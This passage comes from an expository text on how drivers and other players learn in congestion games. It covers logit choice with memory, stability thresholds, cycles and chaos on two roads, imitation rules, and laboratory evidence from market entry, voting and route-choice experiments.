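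But the population moves away from both states as soon as a few drivers use the other road. Near x = 0, the odds of taking the narrow road change from x/(1 − x) to about (x/(1 − x))^(1−σ) × exp(ab) the next day. At σ = 0 and a = 5, the odds grow by a factor of almost exp(1), or 2.7, so a share of 0.1% becomes 0.27%. Partial imitation makes the growth much faster, because raising a small number to a power between 0 and 1 makes it much larger. At σ = 0.5, the same 0.1% becomes 7.9% the next day. Near x = 1, the share on the wide road grows in the same way, with exp(a(1 − b)) in place of exp(ab).

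Coucheney and colleagues prove that with positive T the edges repel the population in every finite game, because forgetting keeps the scores bounded. On the two roads, the daily gap is between −10 and 40 minutes. With σ = 0.5, the accumulated gap eventually stays between −20 and 80, so at λ = 0.1 the narrow road's share stays between about 0.03% and 88%. Without forgetting, an edge can attract the population if it is a Nash equilibrium, as it is when the narrow road has the 12-minute detour.

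### Comparing payoffs without noise

Other models describe how people switch strategies rather than how they choose afresh. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, compare two families of such rules for anti-coordination games. Under pairwise proportional imitation, a driver observes another driver at random and, if that driver's road is quicker, switches with a probability proportional to the time saved. Under direct pairwise comparison, drivers check the other road's delay themselves, so they can switch to a road that nobody uses. Researchers call such direct rules "innovative".

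Under both rules, the Nash share is the only rest point with traffic on both roads, because drivers switch only when they gain. Shares of 0 and 1 are also rest points under imitation, but not under direct comparison, where a driver on a crowded wide road can see that the narrow one is empty.

Choosing directly, without imitation, therefore moves the equilibrium away from Nash only if the choices are noisy, and only some kinds of noise have this effect. Drivers who follow the imitative logit rule often take the slower road, but their equilibrium is still Nash because their errors follow the current split when delays are equal. Errors under the ordinary logit rule pull the split towards one half.

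### A population that mixes imitation with logit choice

Suppose now that a small share of drivers reconsider their road each day. Each of them imitates with probability m, using pairwise proportional imitation, and otherwise applies the logit rule to the latest delays. An imitator who could save g minutes switches with probability rg. The narrow road's share then changes in proportion to

−m × rN × x(1 − x)(x − b) + (1 − m) × (P(x) − x)

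where P(x) is the logit response to the state x. The product x(1 − x) appears because a switch requires a driver on one road to observe a driver on the other.

If b is below one half and m is strictly between 0 and 1, the rest point lies strictly between b and the logit equilibrium. When the narrow road's share is at or below b, logit choosers move towards that road and imitators either do the same or stay put, so the share rises. When the share is at or above the logit equilibrium, imitators leave the narrow road and logit choosers either do the same or stay put, so the share falls. (At x = 0 and x = 1 imitators stay put, but logit choosers still move inwards.) By continuity, the two movements cancel somewhere in between.

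Between b and the logit equilibrium, x is below one half, so x(1 − x) and x − b both grow with x. The imitation term and the logit term therefore both fall as x rises, so they cancel only once. Increasing m strengthens the outflow and weakens the inflow throughout this range, which moves the rest point steadily towards b. When b is above one half, the same argument applies with the roads exchanged.

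The table gives the result for a = 5 and r = 1/40 per minute, the highest r that keeps every switching probability at or below one.

| Probability of imitating, m | Narrow road's share at rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 32.1% |
| 0.9 | 26.8% |
| 0.99 | 21.3% |

Even when nine out of ten revisions are imitation, the equilibrium is about halfway between the logit equilibrium and the Nash equilibrium. Imitators react weakly to small payoff differences, and few of them are on the narrow road, so a few noisy choosers can offset a large amount of imitation.

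The result changes if the same drivers always imitate and the others always use the logit rule. Imitators never return to a slower road once they have left it. If half of drivers are permanent imitators, they all end up on the wide road, and the narrow road carries 23.1% of traffic, all of it logit choosers. With 60% or more permanent imitators, the rest point is exactly the Nash equilibrium. When delays are equal, half of the logit choosers take the narrow road. They make up at most 20% of all traffic, and imitators fill any shortfall from the Nash share. To predict the equilibrium, we therefore need to know whether noise affects everyone occasionally or some people all the time.

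### Innovators and imitators in Schumpeterian games

In *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025), "innovators" and "imitators" are firms playing the game's two strategies; the terms do not refer to two ways of choosing a strategy. Innovators pay to develop a new product, while imitators keep the old technology.

In one of Falniowski and Pliś's numerical examples, an innovator earns 1 against another innovator and 6 against an imitator, while an imitator earns 2 against an innovator and 4 against another imitator. If a share x of firms innovate, the payoff to innovation exceeds the payoff to imitation by 2 − 3x, so this is an anti-coordination game with b = 2/3. Falniowski and Pliś prove that in such games the population converges to the Nash share in continuous time, whenever firms switch only to the better-paying strategy and both strategies are in use at the start.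 The theorem covers revision by imitation and by direct comparison. Neither adds noise, so the long-run share does not shift towards one half.

They acknowledge that firms may be unsure how consumers will receive an innovation, and say that including this uncertainty would require a concept such as quantal response equilibrium. They assume the resulting disturbance is small, but under the logit rule its size depends on λ. In the example k is 3λ, so instead of 67% of firms innovating, about 65% would at λ = 10 and 57% at λ = 1.

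## Does the population reach the equilibrium?

If all drivers choose again every morning, they may never settle at the logit equilibrium. At a = 5 without memory, the equilibrium puts 33.6% of drivers on the narrow road. But if they start evenly split, the share on that road falls to 18.2% on the second day and rises to 52.2% on the third. The swings grow until the narrow road carries 59.9% of the traffic on one day and 12.0% on the next. The average driver then loses 12.1 minutes a day, compared with 8.9 minutes at the equilibrium.

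In *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, Horowitz (1984) examined three models of how travellers choose between two roads over time. Even when the equilibrium was unique, traffic could converge to it, oscillate around it forever or settle somewhere else, typically at a level that depended on the initial traffic or on travellers' initial beliefs about the roads. Horowitz also warned that convergence could be too slow to justify the usual assumption that traffic is close to its equilibrium.

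### The slope at the equilibrium

A population returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance if each day's deviation is smaller than the last. The discounted rule from the previous section gives the size of the next deviation. With L for the log odds ln((1 − x)/x), the rule is

L(n+1) = (1 − σ)L(n) + a(x(n) − b)

Close to the equilibrium share x̄, a small rise in L lowers x by x̄(1 − x̄) times as much. A deviation in today's log odds therefore reappears tomorrow multiplied by

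1 − σ − a·x̄(1 − x̄)

The same factor applies to the share itself, and it is the slope of the map from today's share to tomorrow's. The term 1 − σ comes from memory, which carries part of the deviation over to the next day. The other term comes from the reaction to the latest delays, which pushes the population back and possibly past the equilibrium. The factor is always below 1, so the equilibrium is attracting when the factor is above −1, which means

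a·x̄(1 − x̄) < 2 − σ

For a = 5 and σ = 0.5, the factor is −0.53. Each deviation is about half as large as the one before and on the opposite side of the equilibrium, so the example in the previous section converged to 29.0%. Without memory, the factor is −1.12, so every small deviation grows by 12% a day and the equilibrium is repelling.

Bielawski and colleagues prove that the factor falls steadily as a rises, so each combination of b and σ has one threshold intensity. At the threshold a equals (2 − σ)/(x̄(1 − x̄)), and substituting this into the equilibrium condition gives

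b = x̄ − (σ/(2 − σ)) × x̄(1 − x̄) ln((1 − x̄)/x̄)

The table solves this for b = 0.2. The third column gives the individual intensity λ for 50 thousand cars.

| σ | Threshold a | λ (per minute) | Equilibrium share at the threshold | k at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.09 | 34.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.15 | 26.6% | 15.4 |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 0.20 | 23.1% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 11.4 | 0.23 | 21.2% | 114 |
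| 0 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 20.0% | infinite |

As the intensity of choice rises, drivers without memory stop settling at the equilibrium when it has moved only about halfway from an even split to Nash. A higher intensity would move the equilibrium closer to Nash, but the population would no longer reach it. Heavier traffic has the same effect as a higher intensity, because a = λN. At λ = 0.05 and σ = 1, 50 thousand drivers settle (a = 2.5), while 100 thousand end up in the cycle described above (a = 5).

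Forgetting lowers the threshold in two ways. It weakens the memory term, which would otherwise offset some of the overreaction. It also moves the equilibrium towards one half, where x̄(1 − x̄) is larger and the same change in delay makes more drivers switch. Without memory, the threshold would fall to 6.25 if the equilibrium stayed at 20%, and the move to 34.5% lowers it further to 4.4.

With perfect memory, for any intensity there are games whose equilibrium is stable, since a·b(1 − b) is below 2 whenever b is close enough to 0 or 1. Bielawski and colleagues show that this is no longer true once drivers forget. Their formulas imply that the equilibrium is repelling, however unequal the roads are, at intensities above about 5.9 for σ = 1 and 37 for σ = 0.5.

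They also prove that an attracting equilibrium attracts every path that starts with traffic on both roads, so the slope of the map at the equilibrium determines whether all these paths converge. A path could fail to converge only if the map had a two-day cycle. When the map has turning points, its Schwarzian derivative, an expression in its first three derivatives, is negative, which rules out such a cycle as long as the equilibrium is attracting. Bielawski and colleagues mention another family of learning rules, "follow the regularized leader", under which an attracting Nash equilibrium can coexist with chaos.

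### Cycles and chaos at high intensity

When a is very large, nearly everybody takes whichever road has the smaller accumulated delay, so the population swings between the two roads. The narrow road's accumulated delay minus the wide road's rises by 40 minutes on a day when everybody takes the narrow road and falls by 10 minutes on a day when everybody takes the wide road.

Suppose the totals are almost equal and the narrow road's is slightly better. Everybody takes the narrow road, and the next morning its total is 40 minutes worse. Everybody then takes the wide road, and a day later the difference is 40(1 − σ) − 10 minutes. If σ is above 0.75, this is negative, so everybody returns to the narrow road and the two days repeat. If σ is below 0.75, drivers remember too much of the bad day and stay on the wide road longer.

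For general b, one day on the second road is enough when (1 − σ)(1 − b) < b, that is, when b > (1 − σ)/(2 − σ). The same argument with the roads exchanged gives b < 1/(2 − σ). Bielawski and colleagues prove that if b lies strictly between these two values and a is large enough, the population ends up in a single two-day cycle from all but countably many starting shares. From those exceptions, it lands exactly on the equilibrium.

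If b lies outside this range, a high enough intensity makes the system chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting states for which the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart by more than some fixed distance. Bielawski and colleagues also show that the number of paths an observer with limited precision could tell apart grows, in the long run, by a factor of at least 1.618 a day.

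The range for the two-day cycle widens from the single point 1/2 at σ = 0 to the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 at σ = 0.5, and then to everything between 0 and 1 at σ = 1. In the diagrams that Bielawski and colleagues computed for b = 0.4, the cycle length at σ = 0 doubles repeatedly as intensity rises, until the dynamics become chaotic. At σ = 0.25 chaos starts at a much higher intensity, and at σ = 0.5 only the two-day cycle remains.

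Forgetting therefore makes the population unstable at lower intensities but can prevent chaos. At moderate intensities, memory steadies the population because one day's delays change the totals only a little. At high intensities, memory makes the effect of one bad day last for several days, and when drivers return depends on the exact size of the remaining difference. Small differences in the totals can then change the whole sequence. If drivers forget quickly, little of the difference survives until the next day. Without any memory, chaos is impossible at any intensity, because a higher share today always means a lower share tomorrow and hence a higher share the day after. Such a path can only converge to a rest point or a two-day cycle.

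The proof of chaos relies on a cycle of three days, which implies Li–Yorke chaos. Such a cycle exists if, on some path, the share rises on the first day but is below its starting value on the third. With b = 0.2, σ = 0 and a = 25, a share that starts at 4.2% moves to 69.5%, 0.001% and then 0.14% over the next three days, so the system is chaotic at this intensity.

The next table follows two populations with these parameters. The only difference is that in the second, 50 more of the 50,000 drivers take the narrow road on the first day.

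| Day | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| 7 | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 63.4% | 66.6% |
| 12 | 39.6% | 26.5% |
| 14 | 39.3% | 66.7% |

After two weeks, the share in one population says almost nothing about the share in the other.

Li–Yorke chaos does not always make typical paths unpredictable, because the set of states in its definition can be too small for a randomly chosen starting state to fall in it. At σ = 0.5 and a = 40, a population that starts from an even split soon repeats a three-day pattern, with 99% of drivers on the narrow road on one day and almost nobody there on the next two. The system is formally chaotic because it has a three-day cycle, but nearby paths converge to that cycle. The diagrams of Bielawski and colleagues contain whole regions in which the population settles into a cycle of three, four or five days.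 For a planner, this behavior is closer to the two-day cycle than to the erratic paths in the table.

### Averages over many days

Even when the daily share never settles, its long-run average may be predictable. Dividing the log odds by a gives y = (1/a) ln((1 − x)/x), and the rule becomes

y(n+1) = (1 − σ)y(n) + x(n) − b

At σ = 0, the daily change in y is x(n) − b. Adding up T days gives

y(T) − y(0) = sum of the T shares − Tb

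The left side stays bounded because y falls by less than b when it is above its equilibrium value and rises by less than 1 − b when it is below. Once y has crossed its equilibrium value, it therefore stays within an interval of length 1 around it. Dividing by T shows that the average share tends to b, the exact Nash share, whether the population converges, cycles or behaves chaotically.

In the table's first population, the shares average 22.1% over the first ten days. Its y stays between −0.04 and 0.47, so the average over the first 100 days is less than half a percentage point from 20%.

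The average delay on each road also tends to its Nash value of 8 minutes, because delays are proportional to traffic. But the average driver loses more than 8 minutes, because the narrow road is slow on the days when many drivers use it. The extra loss per driver is 50(x − 0.2)² minutes each day, which raises the average loss over the first ten days of the example to 11.5 minutes.

When drivers forget, the daily change in y has the additional term −σy(n). The same addition then gives

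average of x − b = σ × average of y

This is the equilibrium condition with averages in place of fixed values. The average share can still differ from the equilibrium share, because the average of the log odds differs from the log odds of the average. When a is large, the narrow road in the two-day cycle carries almost everybody on one day and almost nobody on the next, so the average share tends to one half. The table shows the cycle for b = 0.2 and no memory.

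| a | Shares on alternate days | Average share | Equilibrium share | Average loss per driver (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.9% and 12.0% | 35.9% | 33.6% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 88.0% and 0.1% | 44.0% | 29.0% | 20.5 |
| 20 | 98.2% and 0.0% | 49.1% | 25.4% | 24.3 |

As the intensity of choice rises, the logit equilibrium moves towards the Nash equilibrium, but the actual average moves away from it. At a = 10 and a = 20, these drivers lose far more by responding to the previous day's delays than the 12.5 minutes they would lose on average by tossing a coin every morning.

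Under forgetting, some paths have no long-run average. Bielawski and colleagues construct starting states from which the population alternates between ever longer periods near the equilibrium and near the two-day cycle, so the average keeps moving between two values. They confirmed the conditions for this numerically at σ = 0.5 and b = 0.28. At σ = 0, this cannot happen to the average share.

### When drivers revise gradually

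Much of this instability arises because all drivers react to the same delays at the same time. Suppose instead that drivers reconsider at independent random moments and see the current delays when they do. With P(x) for the logit response to the state x, and time measured so that each driver reconsiders once per unit on average, the share follows

dx/dt = P(x) − x

This is the logit dynamic. Cianfanelli and Como describe it as the large-population limit of noisy responses that players make one at a time.

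In a congestion game the logit dynamic always converges. P(x) falls as x rises, so P(x) − x falls too, and it is zero only at x̄. The share therefore rises whenever it is below x̄ and falls whenever it is above. It cannot jump over x̄, because it changes continuously. The distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t), and near x̄ a higher intensity makes it shrink faster. The same argument applies to the continuous-time model with memory from the previous section, because the rate of change of the log odds in that model falls as the log odds rise.

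Gavin and colleagues state a stability condition for this dynamic in terms of the r-Lambert function. They checked it numerically and left a general analysis to future work. For a congestion game, their condition is equivalent to −k·x̄(1 − x̄) ≤ 1, which holds for every positive k. For a coordination game, it becomes k·x̄(1 − x̄) ≤ 1, which the middle equilibrium violates.

Real commuters fall somewhere between the two extremes. Let a share α of drivers reconsider each day, without memory, while the others repeat their last choice:

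x(n+1) = (1 − α)x(n) + αP(x(n))

The slope of P at the equilibrium is −a·x̄(1 − x̄), so a deviation is multiplied by 1 − α − αa·x̄(1 − x̄) every day. The equilibrium is attracting if

α < 2/(1 + a·x̄(1 − x̄))

| a | Equilibrium share | Largest share of drivers that can revise each day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 25.4% | 41.8% |
| 50 | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| 132.5 | 21.0% | 8.7% |

At a = 5, the equilibrium becomes attracting once 6% of drivers keep to their previous road each day. For the population to settle within one percentage point of the Nash equilibrium, more than 90% must do so. Stability depends on how many drivers revise their choice before new information about the delays arrives, so more frequent traffic reports could stabilise the population even if drivers reconsider as often as before.

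In *Modeling the Non-Identical Perception Variance in Day-to-Day Dynamics*, Qu, Gu and colleagues give the corresponding condition for whole road networks, with an eigenvalue replacing −a·x̄(1 − x̄). They also show that the same condition holds if everybody reconsiders daily but responds to a running average of past delays, with α now being the weight of the latest day.

This helps to explain the role of memory. Adding up delays with intensity a is equivalent to averaging them with intensity k = a/σ, so the condition for the discounted rule can also be written as

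σ(1 + k·x̄(1 − x̄)) < 2

For a given *k*, and hence a given equilibrium, longer memory always makes the equilibrium easier to reach. If drivers add up delays and *a* stays fixed, forgetting also lowers *k*, but the lower *k* isn't enough to keep the population stable.

Inertia and averaging together stabilise the equilibrium more than either does alone. In the combined model of Qu and colleagues, travellers first update their predicted delays, and then some of them reconsider their routes. In the two-road example, the equilibrium is stable up to a = 4.4 with neither effect. This limit rises to about 15 if only half of drivers revise each day, or if all of them give yesterday's delays a weight of one half, and to about 52 with both.

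Their paper is mainly about the Weibit choice model, in which people misjudge long journeys by more minutes than short ones. In comparable settings, the Weibit equilibrium remained stable at faster rates of adjustment than the logit equilibrium did. The thresholds above are therefore specific to logit noise, and real traffic may be somewhat easier to stabilise if drivers' errors grow with journey length.

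Gradual revision can be slow, as Horowitz warned. Bagchi and Boyles (2026), in *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping*, study a method for computing stochastic user equilibria that moves the traffic a fixed fraction s of the way towards the logit response at each step. The same formula describes a population in which a share s revises at each step. They prove that for small enough s, each step near the equilibrium of a network multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − s. If 1% of travellers revised each day, halving the distance would take 69 days. On the two roads at a = 5 it would take about 33, because the delays help to correct any deviation. A new road or a change in fuel prices could easily come before the traffic had settled.

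Horowitz's analysis covered only two roads. *Stability of the stochastic equilibrium assignment problem* (1999) calls the analysis "compelling" but considers the limit to two roads a significant restriction, and studies stability in general networks. Cantarella and Watling's *Modelling road traffic assignment as a day-to-day dynamic, deterministic process* (2016) says that research on daily adjustment and research on continuous adjustment developed in parallel, with little connection. The difference matters even in the two-road example, where the same drivers always reach equilibrium if they adjust continuously but may never reach it if they adjust daily.

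### Three rules with the same continuous limit

How people revise their strategies also matters when they do so in discrete steps. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that all become the replicator dynamic as the time step δ shrinks to zero. In continuous time, this dynamic converges to the Nash equilibrium of every two-strategy anti-coordination game. The rules differ only when the steps are longer.

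The first is a biological model in which each strategy's number of users is multiplied by 1 plus δ times its payoff, where δ is the step size. It converges to the Nash equilibrium for every δ. In the game Falniowski and Mertikopoulos use, a strategy's payoff is proportional to the share of the population using the other strategy, so when δ is very large, the new numbers of users are almost exactly in the Nash ratio. A longer step therefore brings the population closer to equilibrium in a single move, without overshooting.

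The second rule is pairwise proportional imitation. If the payoff gap is scaled to be b − x, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from Nash by 1 − δb(1 − b), so the equilibrium is repelling when δ exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). But δ has an upper limit, because larger values would produce shares below zero or above one. For b = 0.2 the limit is 6.25 and instability would need 12.5, so the population always converges. The equilibrium can be repelling only if b is between 1/3 and 2/3. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove chaos for b between about 0.444 and 0.556, but only when δ exceeds a threshold in the upper part of its permitted range.

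The third rule is multiplicative weights, the discounted rule with σ = 0 and a = δ. It loses stability at the same δ as imitation, but nothing limits the size of its steps, and every b except 1/2 leads to chaos at a high enough δ. The δ required can be much higher than under imitation. For b = 0.45, both rules become unstable at a δ of about 8, but three-day cycles appear at about 12.5 under imitation, where δ has an upper limit of 13.2, and at about 55.5 under multiplicative weights.

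Whether imitation is stable on unequal roads depends on the exact form of the rule. Bielawski and colleagues prove that for every two-strategy anti-coordination game, some modification of pairwise proportional imitation produces chaos when the step is long enough. They also construct chaotic rules based on direct comparison. People under these rules switch only to a better option and make no errors, so noise is not what keeps them from settling.

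### Drivers who learn at different speeds

In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) tested mathematically whether a mixed population of drivers with perfect memory is steadier than a uniform one. It might be, because its members would not all overreact by the same amount. Each type i of driver has its own intensity aᵢ and its own initial beliefs about the roads. All types see the same delays, which depend on the total share X of drivers on the narrow road.

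The log odds of type i change by aᵢ(X − b) each day, so they always equal their starting value plus aᵢs, where s is the sum of all past differences X − b. The single number s therefore describes the whole population, however many types there are, and its next value is s + X(s) − b.

The slope of this map is 1 minus the average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all drivers. Since xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is at most 1/4, the slope is above −1 everywhere if every aᵢ is below 8. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the population then converges from every starting point. The same guarantee holds with perfect memory when all drivers are alike, because a·b(1 − b) is below 2 for every b if a is below 8.

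At the equilibrium the total share is b, but the types can divide it in infinitely many ways, and the initial beliefs determine which division the population reaches. In one of the paper's examples, b = 0.3 and half of the drivers have intensity A, with 20% of them starting on the first road. The other half learn faster, with intensity 3A, and 60% of them start on that road. If the population settles, 16.6% of the slower learners and 43.3% of the faster ones use it. The equilibrium becomes repelling when A exceeds about 4.6.

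If b is not one half and all intensities are high enough, the population is Li–Yorke chaotic whatever its mix of types. The average of the total share still tends to b, because the sum of the daily differences X − b equals the change in s, which stays bounded. The average cost of each road also tends to its Nash value, although the drivers as a group lose more than at the equilibrium. In the example, however, the average shares of the individual types generally differ from the shares at which the types would have settled, and they change irregularly as A rises.

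These results assume that nobody forgets. If all types forget at the same rate σ, the effect of their initial beliefs fades and the log odds approach aᵢs, where s is now a discounted sum. The population then has only one equilibrium with traffic on both roads. The slope of the map for s is 1 − σ minus the same average as before, so the population is guaranteed to converge if every aᵢ is below 4(2 − σ). This bound falls from 8 with perfect memory (σ = 0) to 4 with no memory (σ = 1).

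## Do people in experiments land between one half and Nash?

In most experiments with congestion games, average play lies between one half and the Nash share, but it is often so close to Nash that this finding depends on how one calculates the Nash share. The logit rule predicts that more people than in the Nash equilibrium take an option whose Nash share is below one half, and fewer take an option whose Nash share is above one half. Experiments that cover both cases are the most informative, because a liking for one option would raise its share in both.

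The theory assumes a continuum of players, but a laboratory group is small enough that each participant who joins a road noticeably slows it down. The game then has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, a fixed number of people take each road. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everybody chooses at random with the same probabilities, and the average number of people on a road can differ slightly from the number in the pure equilibrium. The logit equilibrium of a group of identical players approaches the mixed equilibrium as the noise vanishes, so the effect of noise should be measured from the mixed equilibrium.

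The battle of the sexes is a congestion game with a group of two. In the version described earlier, each player gives way with probability 25% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues report that participants in a 1989 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues gave way 37% of the time, between the Nash probability and one half. The experimenters matched partners at random, so pairs could not arrange to take turns.

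### Market entry games

In a market entry game, each player either enters a market, which pays less as more players enter, or stays out for a fixed payoff. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) ran two experiments in which 20 players repeatedly made this choice, knowing how many entrants the market could hold. The number of entrants quickly came close to the Nash prediction, although individuals followed very different policies.

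Moderate logit noise is hard to detect in a group of 20, so these results may not rule it out. Suppose entering and staying out give the same payoff when the number of entrants equals the capacity c. Then either c or c − 1 players enter in a pure equilibrium, and each player enters with probability (c − 1)/19 in the mixed equilibrium. The table also shows the average number of entrants in the logit equilibrium. In the table, k is 19λ times the amount by which each extra entrant lowers the payoff.

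| Capacity | Pure Nash | Mixed Nash | Logit, k = 50 | Logit, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 14 or 15 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.9 |

At k = 50, the logit averages are within the range of the pure equilibria, so an experimenter could fairly report that Nash equilibrium accounts for the data. The logit model differs from Nash mainly in predicting that noise raises entry when the capacity is small and lowers it when the capacity is large. In *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (2005), Goeree and Holt apply this reasoning to voting, candidate entry and other participation games, and use it to explain deviations from Nash equilibrium in laboratory data.

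Later entry experiments also found that total entry settles much better than individual behaviour does. In *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Erev and Rapoport varied how much information 12 players received, and entry still converged quickly to equilibrium. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter let players enter one of two markets or stay out, and the markets' capacities changed at random from period to period. Total entry again followed the Nash equilibrium. But *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports substantial differences between individuals that did not diminish with practice. A stable total can therefore come from some people who nearly always enter and others who nearly always stay out, rather than from identical people who randomise.

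Small groups are less predictable. According to *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, behaviour in groups of six depended strongly on the capacity, the entry fee, and whether the same people stayed together. The Nash and logit equilibria of a single round do not depend on whether players meet again, so players in small groups may have been reacting to each other's past behaviour.

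### Voter turnout

Voting has a similar structure. Higher turnout makes voting less worthwhile because each vote is less likely to decide the election. Levine and Palfrey (2007) tested this in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* with laboratory elections between a minority and a majority party. Each supporter of the winner received 105 points and each supporter of the loser 5, while a tie gave everybody 55. Voters learned their own cost of voting, which was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 55 points.

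A vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie, and it is then worth 50 points to the voter. In the Nash equilibrium, people vote if their cost is below 50 times the probability that their vote matters. The next table compares the resulting turnout for six kinds of election with the observed turnout that Merlo and Palfrey (2013) report in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*. Their data cover 1,500 elections.

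| Minority and majority voters | Minority: Nash | Minority: observed | Majority: Nash | Majority: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 and 18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 13 and 14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| 25 and 26 | 24% | 39% | 24% | 36% |

Eleven of the twelve observed rates lie between the Nash rate and one half, and the other is at the Nash rate. The shift is largest in the largest elections, where the Nash rates are furthest from one half. With 25 and 26 voters, for example, the Nash cut-off is about 13 points, and costs are above it more than three times as often as below it, so noise produces more mistaken votes than mistaken abstentions.

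Levine and Palfrey also ran elections with one minority voter and two majority voters. A vote matters so often in these elections that the Nash turnout rates are above one half, at 54% for the minority and 64% for the majority. Noise should therefore reduce turnout, and people did vote less than in the Nash equilibrium. The majority accounted for most of the difference, as expected, because its Nash rate is further above one half.

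*The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game* (Kuo and Wang, 2013) later repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan and found a different result. Participants chose the highest cost at which they would vote, instead of deciding after they saw their cost. The computer then drew the cost and applied their rule. With parties of three and six, turnout was 51.5% in the minority and 41.7% in the majority. With parties of four and five, it was 59.4% and 52.0%. Three of these four rates are above one half, although the Nash rates are all below it.

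Logit noise alone can't easily produce this. If everybody voted half the time, a vote in the closer election would have a 49% chance of mattering and so be worth 24.6 points on average, less than the average cost of 27.5 points. Kuo and Wang found that noise explained only part of the excess. Their participants also kept adjusting their cut-offs from round to round, especially after elections in which one vote could have changed the result.

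### Two roads in the laboratory

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran an experiment very similar to the two-road example. In each of 12 sessions, 18 participants each chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for each user, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for each user. Participants earned 40 units, called talers, minus their travel time. In half the sessions, they learned only the travel time on their own road, and in the other half they learned the travel times on both roads.

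In a pure Nash equilibrium, six people take the side road and everybody earns 10 talers. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each person takes it with probability 31.8%, for an average of 5.72 people. The observed average was 5.98 when participants saw only their own travel time and 6.06 when they saw the times on both roads. These averages are between one half and the mixed equilibrium, as the logit rule predicts, but they are also almost the same as the six people in the pure equilibrium. Selten and colleagues reject the mixed equilibrium and describe the results as fluctuations around the pure one.

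The fluctuations continued to the end of every session. The standard deviation of the number of people on the side road was between 1.5 and 1.9, and seeing both travel times reduced it only slightly. But this is less variation than identical noisy drivers would produce. If 18 people each independently took the side road with probability one third, the standard deviation would be 2.0. If that common probability also changed from day to day, it would be higher.

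Participants also changed roads less often than the logit model predicts. Independent choices with probability one third would give an average of 8 changes per period, but the observed averages were 4.8 and 4.3 in the two versions. Differences between participants explain part of this. One participant in the first version and three in the second never left the main road. If participants had different but fixed probabilities, the expected number of changes would be twice the variance of the number on the side road, which gives 6.4 and 5.6. The observed averages are even lower, so participants must also have tended to repeat their last choice.

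The average share in this experiment is therefore consistent with a logit equilibrium, but the day-to-day behaviour doesn't fit a group of identical people who choose afresh each time.

### Estimates of the intensity of choice

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this method for quantal response equilibria in 1995 and applied it to several earlier experiments. When the payoff gap is linear, researchers can also calculate λ from an average share, using the formula for k from an earlier section.

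The table gives λ for three of the experiments above. The turnout estimate is Merlo and Palfrey's, converted from the value of winning to points. The other values follow from the average shares, with the mixed equilibrium as the Nash share.

| Experiment | λ | Standard deviation of a shock | Payoffs at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter turnout | 0.041 per point | 32 points | 100 points for winning |
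| Two roads, own time shown | 0.56 per taler | 2.3 talers | 10 talers in equilibrium |
| Two roads, both times shown | 0.42 per taler | 3.1 talers | 10 talers in equilibrium |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.55 per payoff unit | 2.3 units | 2 or 6 units |

These values of λ are in different units. For example, Selten and colleagues paid 0.015 German marks per taler, so 0.56 per taler equals 38 per mark. The effective intensity k, which has no unit, is 4.4 in the battle of the sexes. On the two roads, it is 48 when participants saw only their own time and 36 when they saw both.

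The estimates for the roads are very imprecise. Averages in single sessions ranged from 5.85 to 6.17 people on the side road, which correspond to k values of 99 and 26. The estimates also assume that participants allowed for their own effect on congestion. If participants compared only the two travel times, the population would approach six people on the side road as the noise vanished. The average of 6.06 would then imply a k of about 200, and no finite k would give an average of 5.98.

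λ might rise with experience, as people learn which option has the higher payoff, and average play would then drift from one half towards Nash. In the two-road experiment, people changed roads less often over time in every session where they saw both travel times. In the other version, the number of changes rose in two sessions, fell in two and had no clear trend in two. Fewer changes don't necessarily mean a higher λ, since people who form habits also change roads less often.

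### Separating intensity from memory

If people add up past payoffs, average play at rest depends only on a/σ. For example, a k of 48 on the two roads could come from a = 48 and no memory, from a = 4.8 and σ = 0.1, or from a = 0.48 and σ = 0.01. Estimating a and σ separately requires looking at how play changes over time.

If one more person than expected takes the side road by chance, then with a = 4.8 and σ = 0.1 the expected number on that road falls by about 1.1 people the next day, and the deviation then almost disappears. With a = 0.48 and σ = 0.01, the expected number falls by only 0.1 people, but half of this effect remains more than five days later. The size of the first response identifies a, and how fast it fades then identifies σ.

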